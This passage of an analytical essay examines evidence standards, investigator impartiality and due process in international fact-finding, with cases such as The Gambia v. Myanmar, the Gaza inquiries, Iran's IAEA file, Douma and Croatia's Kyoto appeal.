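Prosecutors and judges rely on inquiry reports more freely at an early stage, when the standard of proof is low. In July 2019 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court asked to investigate crimes against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Nearly 500 of the 775 footnotes in her request referred to fact-finding or civil society reports. The judges who approved it cited such reports in almost half of their footnotes and gave little explanation of how they had judged the reports reliable.

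The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar, over the army's 2017 operations against the Rohingya, tested how far such reports could support a final judgment. No criminal court had tried the main events. Before the ruling, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described the Court as lacking the "stabilising crutch" of earlier criminal findings. Instead, the Court had the work of the UN fact-finding mission, which used a reasonable-grounds standard, and of the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which gathers evidence with criminal trials in mind. At the hearings in January 2026, Ko Ko Hlaing, representing Myanmar, called the mission's report a "condemnation without trial", according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*.

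On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. The judgment treats outside fact-finding as a separate question of evidence and deals with each UN body in turn. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic explains the reasoning in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The judges kept the "fully conclusive" standard of proof. They thought the UN fact-finding mission's lower standard called for some caution, but they found its methods rigorous and, on the whole, considered it more credible than similar sources in their earlier cases. They also gave considerable weight to reports by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM).

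A report that uses a low standard of proof can therefore help to prove a case under a high one. The Court weighed the mission's findings alongside other evidence, including testimony from three eyewitnesses in closed session, and Myanmar could contest all of it. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, the judges found that one of the four kinds of genocidal act alleged by The Gambia was not conclusively proved, and they rejected the charge of public incitement by 14 votes to one.

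The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but they disagreed with the majority about what the evidence implied. They thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the army's conduct, so intent to destroy the Rohingya was not the only reasonable explanation. According to Milanovic's *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), they thought the UN bodies' evidence would not prove that intent even if the Court accepted all of it. Better fact-finding might therefore not have persuaded them unless it had produced direct evidence of what the generals intended.

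Milanovic thinks the Court has become more flexible about evidence since the Bosnian and Croatian cases, and that reasonable people can disagree about whether this was justified. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that an army can intend both to drive a group out and to destroy it. He wants courts to test whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation rules out genocide. Commissions could test a state's defence in the same way in only a few pages.

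As of December 2026, Myanmar has two years to report to the Court on what restitution it has made and what compensation it proposes. Its government has called the ruling unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026), but it can't appeal because the judgment is final (Human Rights Watch, *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026).

The outcome gives some support to the case for a low standard in early reports. If the mission had waited for fully conclusive evidence, it would probably have said nothing about genocide in 2018. But the case is a poor guide to how often such warnings are right, because most accusations by commissions never reach the Court.

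### What one alarm proves

Some arithmetic helps show how much evidence a given standard requires. Suppose inspectors monitor 8,000 sites, of which 400 (5%) are violating a treaty. Their monitoring method raises an alarm at 90% of the violating sites and 5% of the compliant ones.

The inspectors will get 360 alarms from the 400 guilty sites. They will also get 380 false alarms from the 7,600 innocent sites, because there are so many more of them. Only 360 of the 740 alarms are genuine, so a site with one alarm has about a 49% chance of being in violation. An investigator who knows only that the method catches 90% of violations could easily assume the chance is also about 90%.

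The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alarm, the odds of a violation are 1 to 19. An alarm is 18 times as likely at a site with a violation as at one without (90% divided by 5%), so one alarm raises the odds to 18 to 19. If a second, equally accurate method also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise by another factor of 18 to 324 to 19, a probability of about 94%.

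This depends heavily on the two alarms being independent. Two intelligence services may seem to confirm each other when both have relied on the same defector. If the second alarm only repeats the first, the probability stays at 49%. Investigators often can't be sure whether the alarms are independent, so the table also gives two cases in between.

| Chance that the second alarm merely repeats the first | Probability of a violation after both alarms |
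|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 63% |
| Certain | 49% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of a shared source raises the probability that the state is innocent from about 6% to 14%. Refugees coached by the same camp leader should likewise count as roughly one witness. OHCHR advises looking for two further sources, but the value of that advice depends on how well investigators check where those sources got their information.

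The starting probability matters too, and investigators rarely state theirs. If 1% of sites were in violation, one alarm would raise the probability of a violation at that site to about 15%. If 20% were, the same alarm would raise it to about 82%. A commission that already distrusts a government may therefore be convinced by a single piece of evidence that would hardly worry it elsewhere. The distrust may be justified, for example by a record of concealment, but the commission should give the reason in its report so that the government can answer it.

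### How sure is sure enough?

To decide whether to announce a finding, investigators need to consider the probability of a violation and compare the harm of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *F* the harm from accusing an innocent state, and *M* the harm from missing a real violation.

If the body announces a finding, it does harm only when the state is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it makes no finding, the harm comes only when the state is guilty, and the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Announcing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

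*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false finding is four times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4+1), or 80%. One alarm from the example would not be enough to meet it, but two independent ones would. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%.

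The formula helps to explain why the experts in Geneva could not agree about grave charges. A false accusation of genocide does more harm than a false accusation of censorship, but failing to recognise a genocide also does more harm than failing to recognise censorship. If both harms are ten times as great, the threshold stays the same. A graver charge needs more proof only if it increases the harm of a false finding by a larger factor than the harm of missing a real violation. Whether it does depends mostly on what people will do with the finding. A wrong report does limited harm if it leads only to further investigation, but could do a great deal if it leads straight to sanctions.

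Nobody can measure these harms precisely. The accused government will stress the harm of a false finding and the victims the harm of missing a real violation, and neither is unreasonable. The formula is still useful because both sides have to argue about these harms openly when they use it. But it leaves out a third choice, to keep investigating. If one more month of work could settle whether two sources are independent, continuing will often be better than announcing a finding on weak evidence or dropping the case.

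### Inspections, findings and sanctions

The same evidence can justify one response and not another. An unnecessary inspection costs money, interrupts work and may expose some secrets, but it also gives an innocent state a chance to clear itself. If missing a violation is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary inspection, an inspection is justified once the probability of a violation exceeds 10%. A single alarm that puts the probability at 49% is well above that threshold. Requiring proof on the balance of probabilities before an inspection would be self-defeating, since inspectors often need to visit the site to find out whether a violation is likely.

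A public finding does more damage, and a later correction may not repair it. Sanctions do even more, much of it to people who had no part in the government's decisions. If wrongly imposed sanctions are nine times as harmful as a failure to impose deserved ones, the threshold for sanctions rises to 90%. Two alarms with a one-in-ten chance of a shared source give a probability of 86%, which would justify a public finding under the 80% threshold but not sanctions. These harm ratios are invented, and a secret weapons programme might be dangerous enough to justify acting on weaker proof, though governments that want sanctions have an incentive to claim this in every case.

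Governments often impose penalties based on a finding without asking for stronger proof, as donors did when they suspended aid to Rwanda in 2012. A fact-finding body whose findings lead automatically to sanctions should apply the standard of proof required for sanctions from the start. If other governments will decide on the penalty later, the body can report at a lower standard, but it should state how certain it is and what evidence would change its conclusion. Those governments then need to require more evidence before they act.

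Treaty drafters can avoid some of this difficulty by making obstruction itself a violation, because a failure to cooperate is far easier to prove than a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's finding against Iran and the OPCW's suspension of Syria both relied at least partly on such failures. But a state may refuse inspectors to protect military secrets or out of anger at its accusers, so the penalty should fit the refusal alone unless there is also proof of a weapons programme.

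## Who counts as an impartial investigator?

A standard of proof protects an accused state only if the investigators apply it evenly. A state that doubts they will may complain that an investigator is biased, that the mandate directs the inquiry at one side, or that the body that ordered the inquiry is hostile. Governments tend to make all three complaints at once, although each needs a different remedy. Replacing an investigator doesn't fix a one-sided mandate, which has to be reworded. If the state distrusts the body that ordered the inquiry, it will also distrust the replacement unless someone else chooses them.

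### Signs of a biased investigator

Actual bias means that an investigator has already decided against one side or wants it to lose. Outsiders can rarely prove what someone thinks, so courts usually ask whether a reasonable observer who knew the facts would suspect bias. Lawyers disagree about whether this test applies to UN investigators. Nesbitt's *Due Process in UN Commissions of Inquiry* quotes UN experts who reviewed how Israel and the Palestinian authorities had investigated their own conduct in the Gaza war of 2008–2009. The experts asked whether an investigator "is or is likely to be biased" and thought that similar considerations applied to investigators as to judges. The UN could hardly justify holding its own commission members to a lower standard than the governments they investigate.

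Challengers most often rely on something the investigator has said, which matters more the closer it comes to the question under investigation. A professor who has written that some blockades are illegal has taken a position on the law, but one who has called a particular blockade a war crime has answered a question the inquiry is supposed to decide. In 2004 the judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone disqualified a colleague, Geoffrey Robertson, for a statement of this second kind. He had written that an organisation connected to the defendants had committed war crimes, as UN Watch's *LSE Law Professor Urged to Step Down from U.N Gaza Inquiry* recounts. He stayed on the court and sat in other cases.

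Paid work for a party raises a different suspicion, because a lawyer owes loyalty to a client. Even a small fee can matter if the work was recent and concerned the same dispute.

Nationality is a cruder test. The Hague rules let each state appoint one of its own nationals, while the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, excludes nationals of the warring parties from its investigating chambers. Either rule can be fair if it treats both sides alike. Ethnicity and religion don't show whether an investigator will be impartial. Opinio Juris' *The Inevitable Attack on the Goldstone Commission* (2009) defended Richard Goldstone against the charge of bias partly by noting that he was Jewish and a trustee of the Hebrew University. The trusteeship was a real connection to Israel that a candidate should disclose.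 But if his religion counted as evidence of how he would judge, a government could use the same reasoning to reject an investigator for being Jewish or Muslim.

### Three disputed commissioners

Christine Chinkin, a law professor in London, joined Goldstone's Gaza mission in April 2009. That January, during the war, she and more than two dozen other academics had signed a letter in the Sunday Times under the headline "Israel's Bombardment of Gaza is Not Self-Defense—It's a War Crime". At a meeting with NGOs in May, she said the letter had dealt only with whether Israel was entitled to go to war, which the mission was not examining. UN Watch, a pro-Israeli NGO, correctly replied in an August petition for her disqualification that the letter had also called Israel's conduct "prima facie war crimes". The letter also condemned Hamas's rocket attacks as war crimes, but the mission's members were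 supposed to investigate both sides without having already judged either.

Goldstone said he had no doubt that Chinkin could keep an open mind. He also argued that the mission was not even "quasi-judicial", so the rules for judges did not apply. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to UN Watch, Goldstone had conceded to a South African newspaper that the letter would have disqualified Chinkin from a formal judicial inquiry. The mission rejected the petition, and Chinkin stayed.

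Goldstone's argument is hard to reconcile with the mission's claim to be impartial. Nesbitt asks what that claim could mean if the appearance of bias did not count against it. Seven specialists in international law met that November, and Chatham House's *Report of an Expert Meeting which Assessed Procedural Criticisms* records their complete confidence in Chinkin's integrity and their view that her participation had not harmed the mission's conclusions. But they also said that missions should avoid any perception of bias. By that test she should have stepped aside, whether or not she was biased.

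William Schabas, a Canadian expert on genocide law, became chair of the next Gaza inquiry in August 2014. Israel objected that he was a vocal critic of the country who had called for the indictment of its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In early 2015 Israel added that the Palestine Liberation Organisation had paid him $1,300 for a legal opinion in 2012. Schabas replied that he had given similar advice to many governments and organisations. The Human Rights Council's bureau asked UN lawyers for an opinion, but he resigned in February before they gave one, saying he did not want the dispute to overshadow the report. Mary McGowan Davis, a former New York judge who was already a member, took over as chair, and the commission published its report in June instead of March. In his resignation letter, which Nesbitt quotes, Schabas said nobody had asked him for details of his past statements or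 activities on the conflict before appointing him.

The dispute over Miloon Kothari, an Indian human rights expert, concerned remarks he made while in office. He was an original member of the commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel. In a 2022 interview he complained of social media "controlled largely by, whether it's the Jewish lobby, or it's specific NGOs", and questioned why Israel was a member of the UN. The commission's chair, Navi Pillay, said that critics had deliberately misquoted him. Pollard (2026) answers in *Another evidence-free UN genocide charge against Israel* that the transcript contained those exact words. The Council's President told Pillay that people could reasonably read the remarks as stigmatising Jews. Kothari apologised in August for the phrase about the Jewish lobby, which undercut Pillay's defence, but he kept his seat for three more years.

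All three original members gave notice in July 2025. UN Human Rights Council's *Human Rights Council President appoints Members of the Commission of Inquiry* (2025), a press release of 27 November, names Srinivasan Muralidhar, a former chief justice of an Indian state, as the new chair and Florence Mumba, a Zambian judge who had served on the Yugoslavia tribunal, as a new member. Chris Sidoti, an Australian human rights lawyer who had been a member since 2021, returned to the third seat. These three make up the commission as of December 2026. According to Bakshi's *Israel Must End War Crimes In Occupied Palestinian Territory & Genocide In Gaza* (2026), Muralidhar was leading the commission when it reported to the General Assembly in late October. Critics have not always noticed the change. In June 2026 Pollard attacked the report on Palestinian children by citing Pillay's record, although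 she had already left.

### Who rules on a challenge

No independent person ruled on any of these objections. UN Watch had to ask Chinkin to step down, or ask her colleagues or the Council's President to remove her. Israel had no formal way to bring a challenge either.

Other institutions establish in advance who rules on a challenge to impartiality. In Sierra Leone, Robertson's fellow judges decided whether to disqualify him after he declined to withdraw. At the International Criminal Court, appeal judges decide whether to disqualify a prosecutor. Under the UN's model rules for arbitration, a party may challenge an arbitrator over "justifiable doubts" about impartiality. If the arbitrator does not withdraw and the other party opposes the challenge, an outside authority decides.

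Without such a procedure, the outcome depends on how much pressure the investigator can stand. Schabas left over a modest fee, while Kothari stayed after the Council's President had criticised him. The lack of a procedure also harms unbiased investigators. If UN lawyers had found that one old legal opinion was no obstacle, Schabas could have answered his critics and finished the work.

### The 2009 mandate and how the mission reread it

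On 12 January 2009 the Human Rights Council called for a mission to investigate violations "by the occupying Power, Israel, against the Palestinian people", which limited the inquiry to one side. By also referring to "the current aggression", the Council assumed part of the answer. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, declined to lead the mission on those terms. Richard Goldstone also refused at first, then agreed on new wording with the Council's President. The new wording covered all violations "that might have been committed" by anyone in the context of the fighting.

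The Council never voted on the new wording. In *Letter from Israel Ambassador Leshno-Yaar to Goldstone*, Israel's ambassador in Geneva (Leshno-Yaar, 2009) repeated his government's refusal to cooperate and argued that no individual's statement could change a mandate. The specialists at Chatham House disagreed, pointing out that the Council's resolutions are not binding and that the Council had left the appointment to its President and had not objected to his text. They also thought the original mandate conflicted with a 1991 General Assembly declaration that fact-finding should be "comprehensive, objective, impartial and timely". Theirs is the better view of whether the mission could investigate both sides. But a confirming vote would have taken away Israel's argument, and the Council chose not to hold one. When it endorsed the report that October, its resolution condemned Israel and did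 not mention Hamas.

Commissioners have found other ways around a narrow mandate. HPCR describes a mission to the Gazan town of Beit Hanoun whose mandate covered only Israeli attacks. Because the same resolution urged "all concerned parties" to respect the laws of war, the members also drew conclusions about Hamas. Dates can also make a mandate one-sided. The Secretary-General first told a team investigating massacres in Congo to start from 1996. He moved the start back to March 1993 after the Congolese government complained that the later date left out earlier ethnic violence and the arrival of armed groups from Rwanda. This was the cleanest of these corrections because the person who wrote the mandate changed it openly at the accused state's request.

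Reinterpreting a mandate is riskier. HPCR warns that commissioners look unfair if they follow a biased mandate, but face accusations of exceeding their authority if they go beyond it.

### The open-ended mandate of 2021

The present commission's mandate is worded more evenly. It covers all alleged violations in the Occupied Palestinian Territory "and in Israel", whoever committed them. It also covers the "root causes" of the conflict and has no end date.

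Critics say that this singles Israel out. Alan Baker, a former legal adviser to Israel's foreign ministry, argues in JCPA's *The UN “Commission of Inquiry” into the Israel-Gaza Conflict* that the mandate violates the equality of UN members. A state under permanent investigation can never say that the inquiry is over. The mandate's reference to root causes "including systematic discrimination and repression" suggests what the commission should expect to find. Critics also object to how the commission has used its mandate. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli group challenges UN commission of inquiry over double standards* describes a study of nine commission reports by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group. The study found that the commission traced Israeli violations to named officials and state policy but often attributed Palestinian ones to "armed groups" or "militants".

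The commission's defenders can point to its reports on Palestinian conduct. A detailed 2024 investigation found that Hamas led and coordinated the attack of 7 October 2023, and that its military wing and six other groups deliberately attacked civilians. The UN Commission of Inquiry also examined Palestinian attacks in its May 2026 report. Defenders can also argue that the long mandate suits a long conflict. Earlier Gaza inquiries disbanded before the next war, so each new team had to start again.

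The Institute's comparison deserves serious attention, but it cannot separate bias from missing evidence. Israel has not let the commission in, and a state's ministries and chain of command leave more public evidence than an armed group's. A better test would compare how far up each side's hierarchy the commission assigned blame in incidents where the evidence against each side was equally good. The missing end date is easier to fix. The Council has renewed its Syria commission by periodic votes since 2011, and it could do the same here without interrupting the work. Regular votes would let Israel's supporters argue for changes, though they would probably lose them.

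### When the state distrusts the appointing body

New members and better wording have not changed Israel's position. Muralidhar and Mumba replaced the two members who had drawn the most criticism. The new members' official biographies list long judicial careers and no earlier work on this conflict. Israel still refused to cooperate and dismissed their reports.

Israel's deeper complaint is about the Council, which debates Israel under a standing agenda item that no other country has. Pollard counts nine special sessions on Israel and five on Syria. Goldstone himself wrote in 2011 that the Council's history of bias against Israel "cannot be doubted". China has also objected to selective scrutiny in its criticisms of the UN's human rights bodies, according to Mads Andenæs's foreword to Bergsmo and Stahn.

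Selective attention is unfair to the state that receives it, and more so to victims elsewhere. But it doesn't show that a particular finding is false, just as a driver can't disprove a speeding charge by pointing to other drivers the police ignored. Selective attention does justify taking the choice of investigators away from the Council. At present the Council's President, an ambassador from a member state, chooses them. The President need not share the majority's views (the one who appointed the current members was Swiss), but an accused state can't be sure of that.

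### Choosing investigators and removing them

| Remedy | Complaint it addresses | Effect on the three disputes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Biased person | Could have revealed Schabas's paid opinion before his appointment | Someone must act on what candidates disclose |
| Standing roster | Biased person or appointing body | Would have given Chinkin a reason not to sign the letter | States can fight over the roster instead |
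| Members approved by the parties | Biased person or appointing body | Would have let Israel object before work began | The accused state can reject everyone |
| Fixed terms | Members who want reappointment or defend their earlier reports | Little | The commission loses experience |
| Outside ruling on recusal | Biased person | Would have given each challenge a reasoned answer | It cannot repair a mandate |

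Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and OHCHR has recommended it since 2015. It would not have helped with Kothari, because he caused offence a year after his appointment. To cover conduct during a member's term, a commission needs a continuing duty like the one the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission imposes. Its rules forbid members to make public statements that cast legitimate doubt on their impartiality, and Chatham House notes that members take great care when they write or speak about disputes that might come before them. The Commission has a standing membership elected by states, but it cannot normally investigate without the consent of the states involved, and it has had very little work.

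The accused state can have a say in choosing investigators without having a veto. In some arbitrations, an outside authority sends both sides the same list of names, and each side strikes out those it objects to and ranks the rest. A UN inquiry could let the state strike, for example, two of ten names without giving reasons. If the state refused to take part, the authority would appoint from the full list. Someone outside the Council, such as the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, could draw up the list and rule on later challenges within a few weeks.

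Fixed terms matter more for a permanent commission than for a temporary one. Sidoti was a member when the commission concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, and he has since helped to investigate whether it is continuing. He formed that opinion by examining evidence, which is different from signing a letter before investigating. Still, an investigator who has endorsed a grave finding has a reason to defend it, and a single term of four or five years would bring in people without that reason.

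Strict rules on investigators' earlier opinions might exclude everyone who knows the subject. If any earlier criticism of the accused state disqualified a candidate, a government's own misconduct could rule out the best-informed people by prompting them to criticize it.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It would exclude people who had publicly judged the conduct under investigation or recently worked for a party on the same dispute, but allow those who had criticised the state over other events or written about the law. Excluding two dozen people who signed a letter about that conduct would still leave most of the world's experts on the laws of war. A commission can also choose members for their skill in weighing evidence and have specialists on the region advise them. The rule would sometimes exclude a good investigator over one careless sentence, but the commission could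 usually find another, and the accused state would have one less reason to ignore the report.

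## Can the accused state test the evidence and correct a wrong finding?

Even impartial investigators make mistakes, and the accused state can often spot them if it sees the evidence. But an interview transcript can lead a government to the person interviewed, and a satellite image or an intercepted call can reveal how a foreign intelligence service works. Investigators collect more evidence when they promise to keep it secret, but the state can then check less of it.

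### Open files and closed files

Article 90 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governs inquiries by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, requires unusually full disclosure. Under the procedure described in a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, five members of the Commission and one nominee from each side investigate together. Both sides may present and challenge evidence. The investigators can also gather their own evidence, but they must disclose all of it to both sides and to any other state concerned, and each of these may comment. Article 90 keeps the report private unless all the parties ask for publication.

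According to the ICRC's casebook, these terms apply only if the parties to a conflict recognise the Commission's competence, either in general or for the case at hand. The Commission carried out its first investigation only in 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic travelling with international monitors in eastern Ukraine. It acted at the monitors' request rather than under Article 90.

Article 90 makes no exception for witnesses at risk. UN commissions of inquiry protect such witnesses by keeping their files closed. The North Korea commission cited its confidential witnesses by code, which helps readers see when several findings depend on one person but doesn't let them ask how that person knew.

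A trusted outsider could read the closed file on the state's behalf. In 2009 the Security Council created a similar role, an Ombudsperson who reviews requests from people and companies to be removed from its al-Qaida sanctions list. Several governments have agreed to show the Ombudsperson classified material that those on the list cannot see. A reviewer of this kind could put an accused state's questions to a commission and report whether the file supports the finding. The state, which now has to trust the commission, would have to trust the reviewer instead.

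### The documents Iran could not examine

From 2005, the United States and other governments gave the IAEA intelligence documents that seemed to link Iran to explosives tests and to work on a missile warhead. The agency showed Iranian officials some of the material, but the governments that supplied it did not let the agency hand over all of it.

In early 2008 Iran rejected the documents as false and irrelevant, according to The New York Sun's *Iran Rejects Link to Weapons Work, IAEA Says*. The same article said the agency considered the other main questions about Iran's past resolved or no longer outstanding, so the disputed documents became the chief obstacle to closing the file. That September Iran sent formal comments on the Director General's latest report, which the agency circulated to member states (IAEA 2008). A year later Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote that the United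 States had supplied no originals because it had only forgeries, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. The agency complained that Iran was refusing it documents, site visits and interviews. But it also told its Board in 2009 that some governments' limits on what Iran could see were making detailed discussion harder.

A proper check for forgery requires both the suspect papers and genuine ones to compare them with. In 2003 the agency exposed forged papers about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq by comparing their form, contents and signatures with other correspondence. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), a one-sided article, complains that the agency showed less concern about the missing security markings on the Iranian documents, but missing markings prove little, since officials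 don't mark every working paper. In Iran's case, the genuine letters were in Iranian ministries and the best copies of the suspect ones were abroad, so neither side could make the full comparison alone.

Later evidence makes wholesale forgery less likely. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. FDD (2019), a Washington group that campaigns for pressure on Iran, says the archive gave new insight into a programme that the agency had judged in 2015 to have produced only feasibility studies and some technical skills. But the archive also came from a hostile government, and Iran called it a fabrication too.

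In June 2025, Iranian officials again accused the agency of relying on "fabricated documents", Iran International reported. They also said they had shown a senior inspector physical traces of sabotage at two sites and would supply the paperwork "when appropriate". Iran also complained that some of the allegations were new to it, but it was in a weak position to demand prompt disclosure while holding back its own evidence.

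If a fact-finding body receives a document it cannot show to the accused state, it should use the document mainly as a lead. Inspectors can use it to decide where to look, and the evidence they collect there can support a finding if the state has a chance to test it.

### Checking a sample without trust

Chemical samples are easier to test fairly than secret documents because both sides can have part of each sample, which is roughly how the process works under the Chemical Weapons Convention and OPCW practice.

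1. The state's representatives take the sample while the inspectors watch, or the inspectors take it themselves if the state agrees.
2. The state may keep part of the sample or take a duplicate.
3. The inspectors seal the containers and record everyone who handles them. This record is the chain of custody.
4. The OPCW sends portions to at least two laboratories that have passed its tests. It adds control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the laboratories which are which.
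5. The laboratories report separately. If one of them finds a nerve agent in a clean control, the OPCW knows not to rely on that result.
6. If the state disputes the result, it can have its own portion analysed and publish the comparison.

If two laboratories each wrongly report a chemical in one test out of 100, and their errors are independent, both will make that mistake in one test out of 10,000. But if someone contaminated the sample before the inspectors divided it, both laboratories will correctly detect the contamination, and their matching results will be misleading. Laboratories also cannot determine who left a substance at a site, so even perfect analysis would not settle Iran's claim of sabotage.

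The method can help even when inspectors cannot reach the site. They never reached Khan Shaykhun after the 2017 sarin attack, and the samples they received had an incomplete chain of custody. But samples from both the Syrian government and its opponents contained signs of sarin. An accused state has little ground to dispute a result that its own sample confirms.

### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

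The OPCW investigated the 2018 attack on Douma at the request of Syria, the accused state, and had physical evidence. The mission was to gather facts about the alleged attack and consult Syria on which sites to visit, according to a redacted interim report by OPCW (2020). An advance team set out on 12 April, five days after the attack, but inspectors did not reach the site until 21 April. The final report in March 2019 concluded that the chemical was probably chlorine. The inspectors noted signs of tampering at the site and had no power to say who was responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*.

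The public learned through leaks that two inspectors disputed the work. In an engineering assessment that appeared online in May 2019, Ian Henderson wrote that the two chlorine cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If he was right, the scene was probably staged and Syria was innocent. That November, WikiLeaks published a 2018 email in which the other inspector protested that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence.

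The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, responded in February 2020 with the results of an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and that the other inspector had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias stood by the report and said the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The second inspector's departure date was relevant because later work could have answered his concerns. But the inquiry was not a technical review, and Henderson's job title did not affect whether his calculations were right.

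The attribution team gave a better answer in 2023, when it concluded after two years that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. OPCW (2023) traces the helicopter to Dumayr airbase and places the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and examined how the cylinders could have caused the damage. These findings and the lack of concrete evidence of staging make the dissenters' explanation very unlikely. However, the team belonged to the organisation the dissenters had criticised.

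Nobody can now retest the cylinders. Syria kept them, moved them to another site without the OPCW's consent, and in 2021 told the organisation that an air attack there had destroyed them. Inspectors who leave decisive evidence with the accused state risk losing it, either by accident or because the state acts in bad faith.

The OPCW could have avoided much of the damage by publishing the disagreement, as the Dogger Bank commission did when it recorded the Russian commissioner's objection beside the majority's view. An annex with Henderson's calculations and the outside engineers' reply would have let other specialists compare them in 2019. The disagreement came out through leaks instead, which Syria and Russia could present as proof of a cover-up.

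### A witness changes his story

In January 2015, the defector Shin Dong-hyuk admitted that parts of his story were wrong, which forced members of the UN commission on North Korea to defend their report. North Korea had released a video of his father the previous October. According to VOA, Shin's biographer, Blaine Harden, said that Shin had changed the dates and places of major events. Newser's *North Korea Defector Walks Back Parts of His Story* reported that Shin now said he had spent most of his imprisonment in Camp 18, not the harsher Camp 14, though Harden maintained that guards had brutally tortured him.

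North Korea called the whole report invalid and asked the UN to drop its resolutions. Michael Kirby, the commission's former chair, replied that the retraction was "not significant" for its conclusions, according to the South China Morning Post. He later told a Washington audience that the report referred to Shin's testimony about twice, NK News reported. AP's *U.N. official backs N. Korea abuses despite defector’s changes* (2015) reports that Marzuki Darusman, another former commissioner and by then the UN's investigator for North Korea, also stood by the findings.

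They were probably right, but both men were judging their own report. A more convincing reply would have listed each passage that cited Shin and shown what other evidence supported it. There were only about two references to check, so this might not have taken long.

Kirby had no power to publish even a short correction. In VOA's *Investigator*, he explained that the commissioners had finished their work and could no longer change the text. He said only the most critical changes in evidence would justify reopening a decision. That test is reasonable, but readers should also be told about smaller errors.

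North Korea could challenge Shin's public testimony but not the commission's confidential interviews. Outsiders have had no way to check those interviews for errors, so the lack of known errors is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

### The Kyoto Protocol's built-in second look

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, gave an accused state two chances to answer before a final decision, and in some cases an appeal. Its enforcement branch had ten members with legal experience, who served as individuals, not government representatives. A case usually began when expert reviewers questioned a country's figures. *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC secretariat, 2005) sets an ordinary timetable and a faster one, used in Croatia's case, for disputes about a country's eligibility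 to trade emissions.

| Step | Ordinary time limit | Faster time limit | Croatia's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The branch decides whether to proceed | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 September 2009 |
| The state replies in writing | 10 weeks from notice | 4 weeks from notice | 9 October |
| The branch holds a hearing, if the state asks | 4 weeks after the request or reply | 2 weeks after the request or reply | 11 October |
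| The branch adopts a preliminary finding | 4 weeks after the hearing | 2 weeks after the hearing, or sooner | 13 October |
| The state answers the preliminary finding | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 November |
| The branch adopts a final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 26 November |
| The state may appeal | 45 days | 45 days | 14 January 2010 |

The branch had to give the state all the information it considered, identify which parts it had used and accept written comments on them. The state could send representatives and present experts at the hearing, which was normally public, but its representatives had to leave while members decided. Both the preliminary finding and the final decision had to include reasons. If the state stayed silent, the preliminary finding became final.

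If every step took the maximum time, the ordinary process would last about 35 weeks. Most of the evidence was emissions figures, many of them from the accused state, so disclosing it endangered no witnesses. That made openness much easier than it would be for a commission investigating torture.

### Croatia's appeal

Croatia wanted to add 3.5 million tonnes to its emissions for 1990, the base year for its target under the Kyoto Protocol. This would have raised its baseline of 31.7 million tonnes by about 11% and allowed it to emit more. Croatia argued that in 1990, when it was still part of Yugoslavia, power stations in other republics had supplied much of its electricity. The parties to the Protocol's parent treaty had accepted the addition in 2006.

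The enforcement branch held that this decision did not apply under the Protocol, which allowed some countries to choose a different base year but not to add tonnes to that year's emissions. In UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2009), nine members voted to confirm the preliminary finding and one abstained. The branch declared Croatia non-compliant, told it to produce a plan to correct its figures and suspended it from emissions trading. It also suggested that Croatia raise its special circumstances with the Protocol's member governments.

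Croatia appealed to those governments one day before the deadline. A state could appeal only if it believed the enforcement branch had denied it due process. Most of UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) nonetheless concerns how to interpret the treaties and why Slovenia and Iceland had received better treatment, though two of its complaints are about procedure.

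Croatia said the branch had relied on a remark by the European Union's delegation at the 2006 conference without explaining how it understood the remark or letting Croatia respond in writing. The branch cited the passage in a footnote, but stated in its decision that Croatia could comment on all the information considered. The objection has some merit if the remark influenced the outcome, because a state may not realise that it needs to respond to a remark cited in a footnote.

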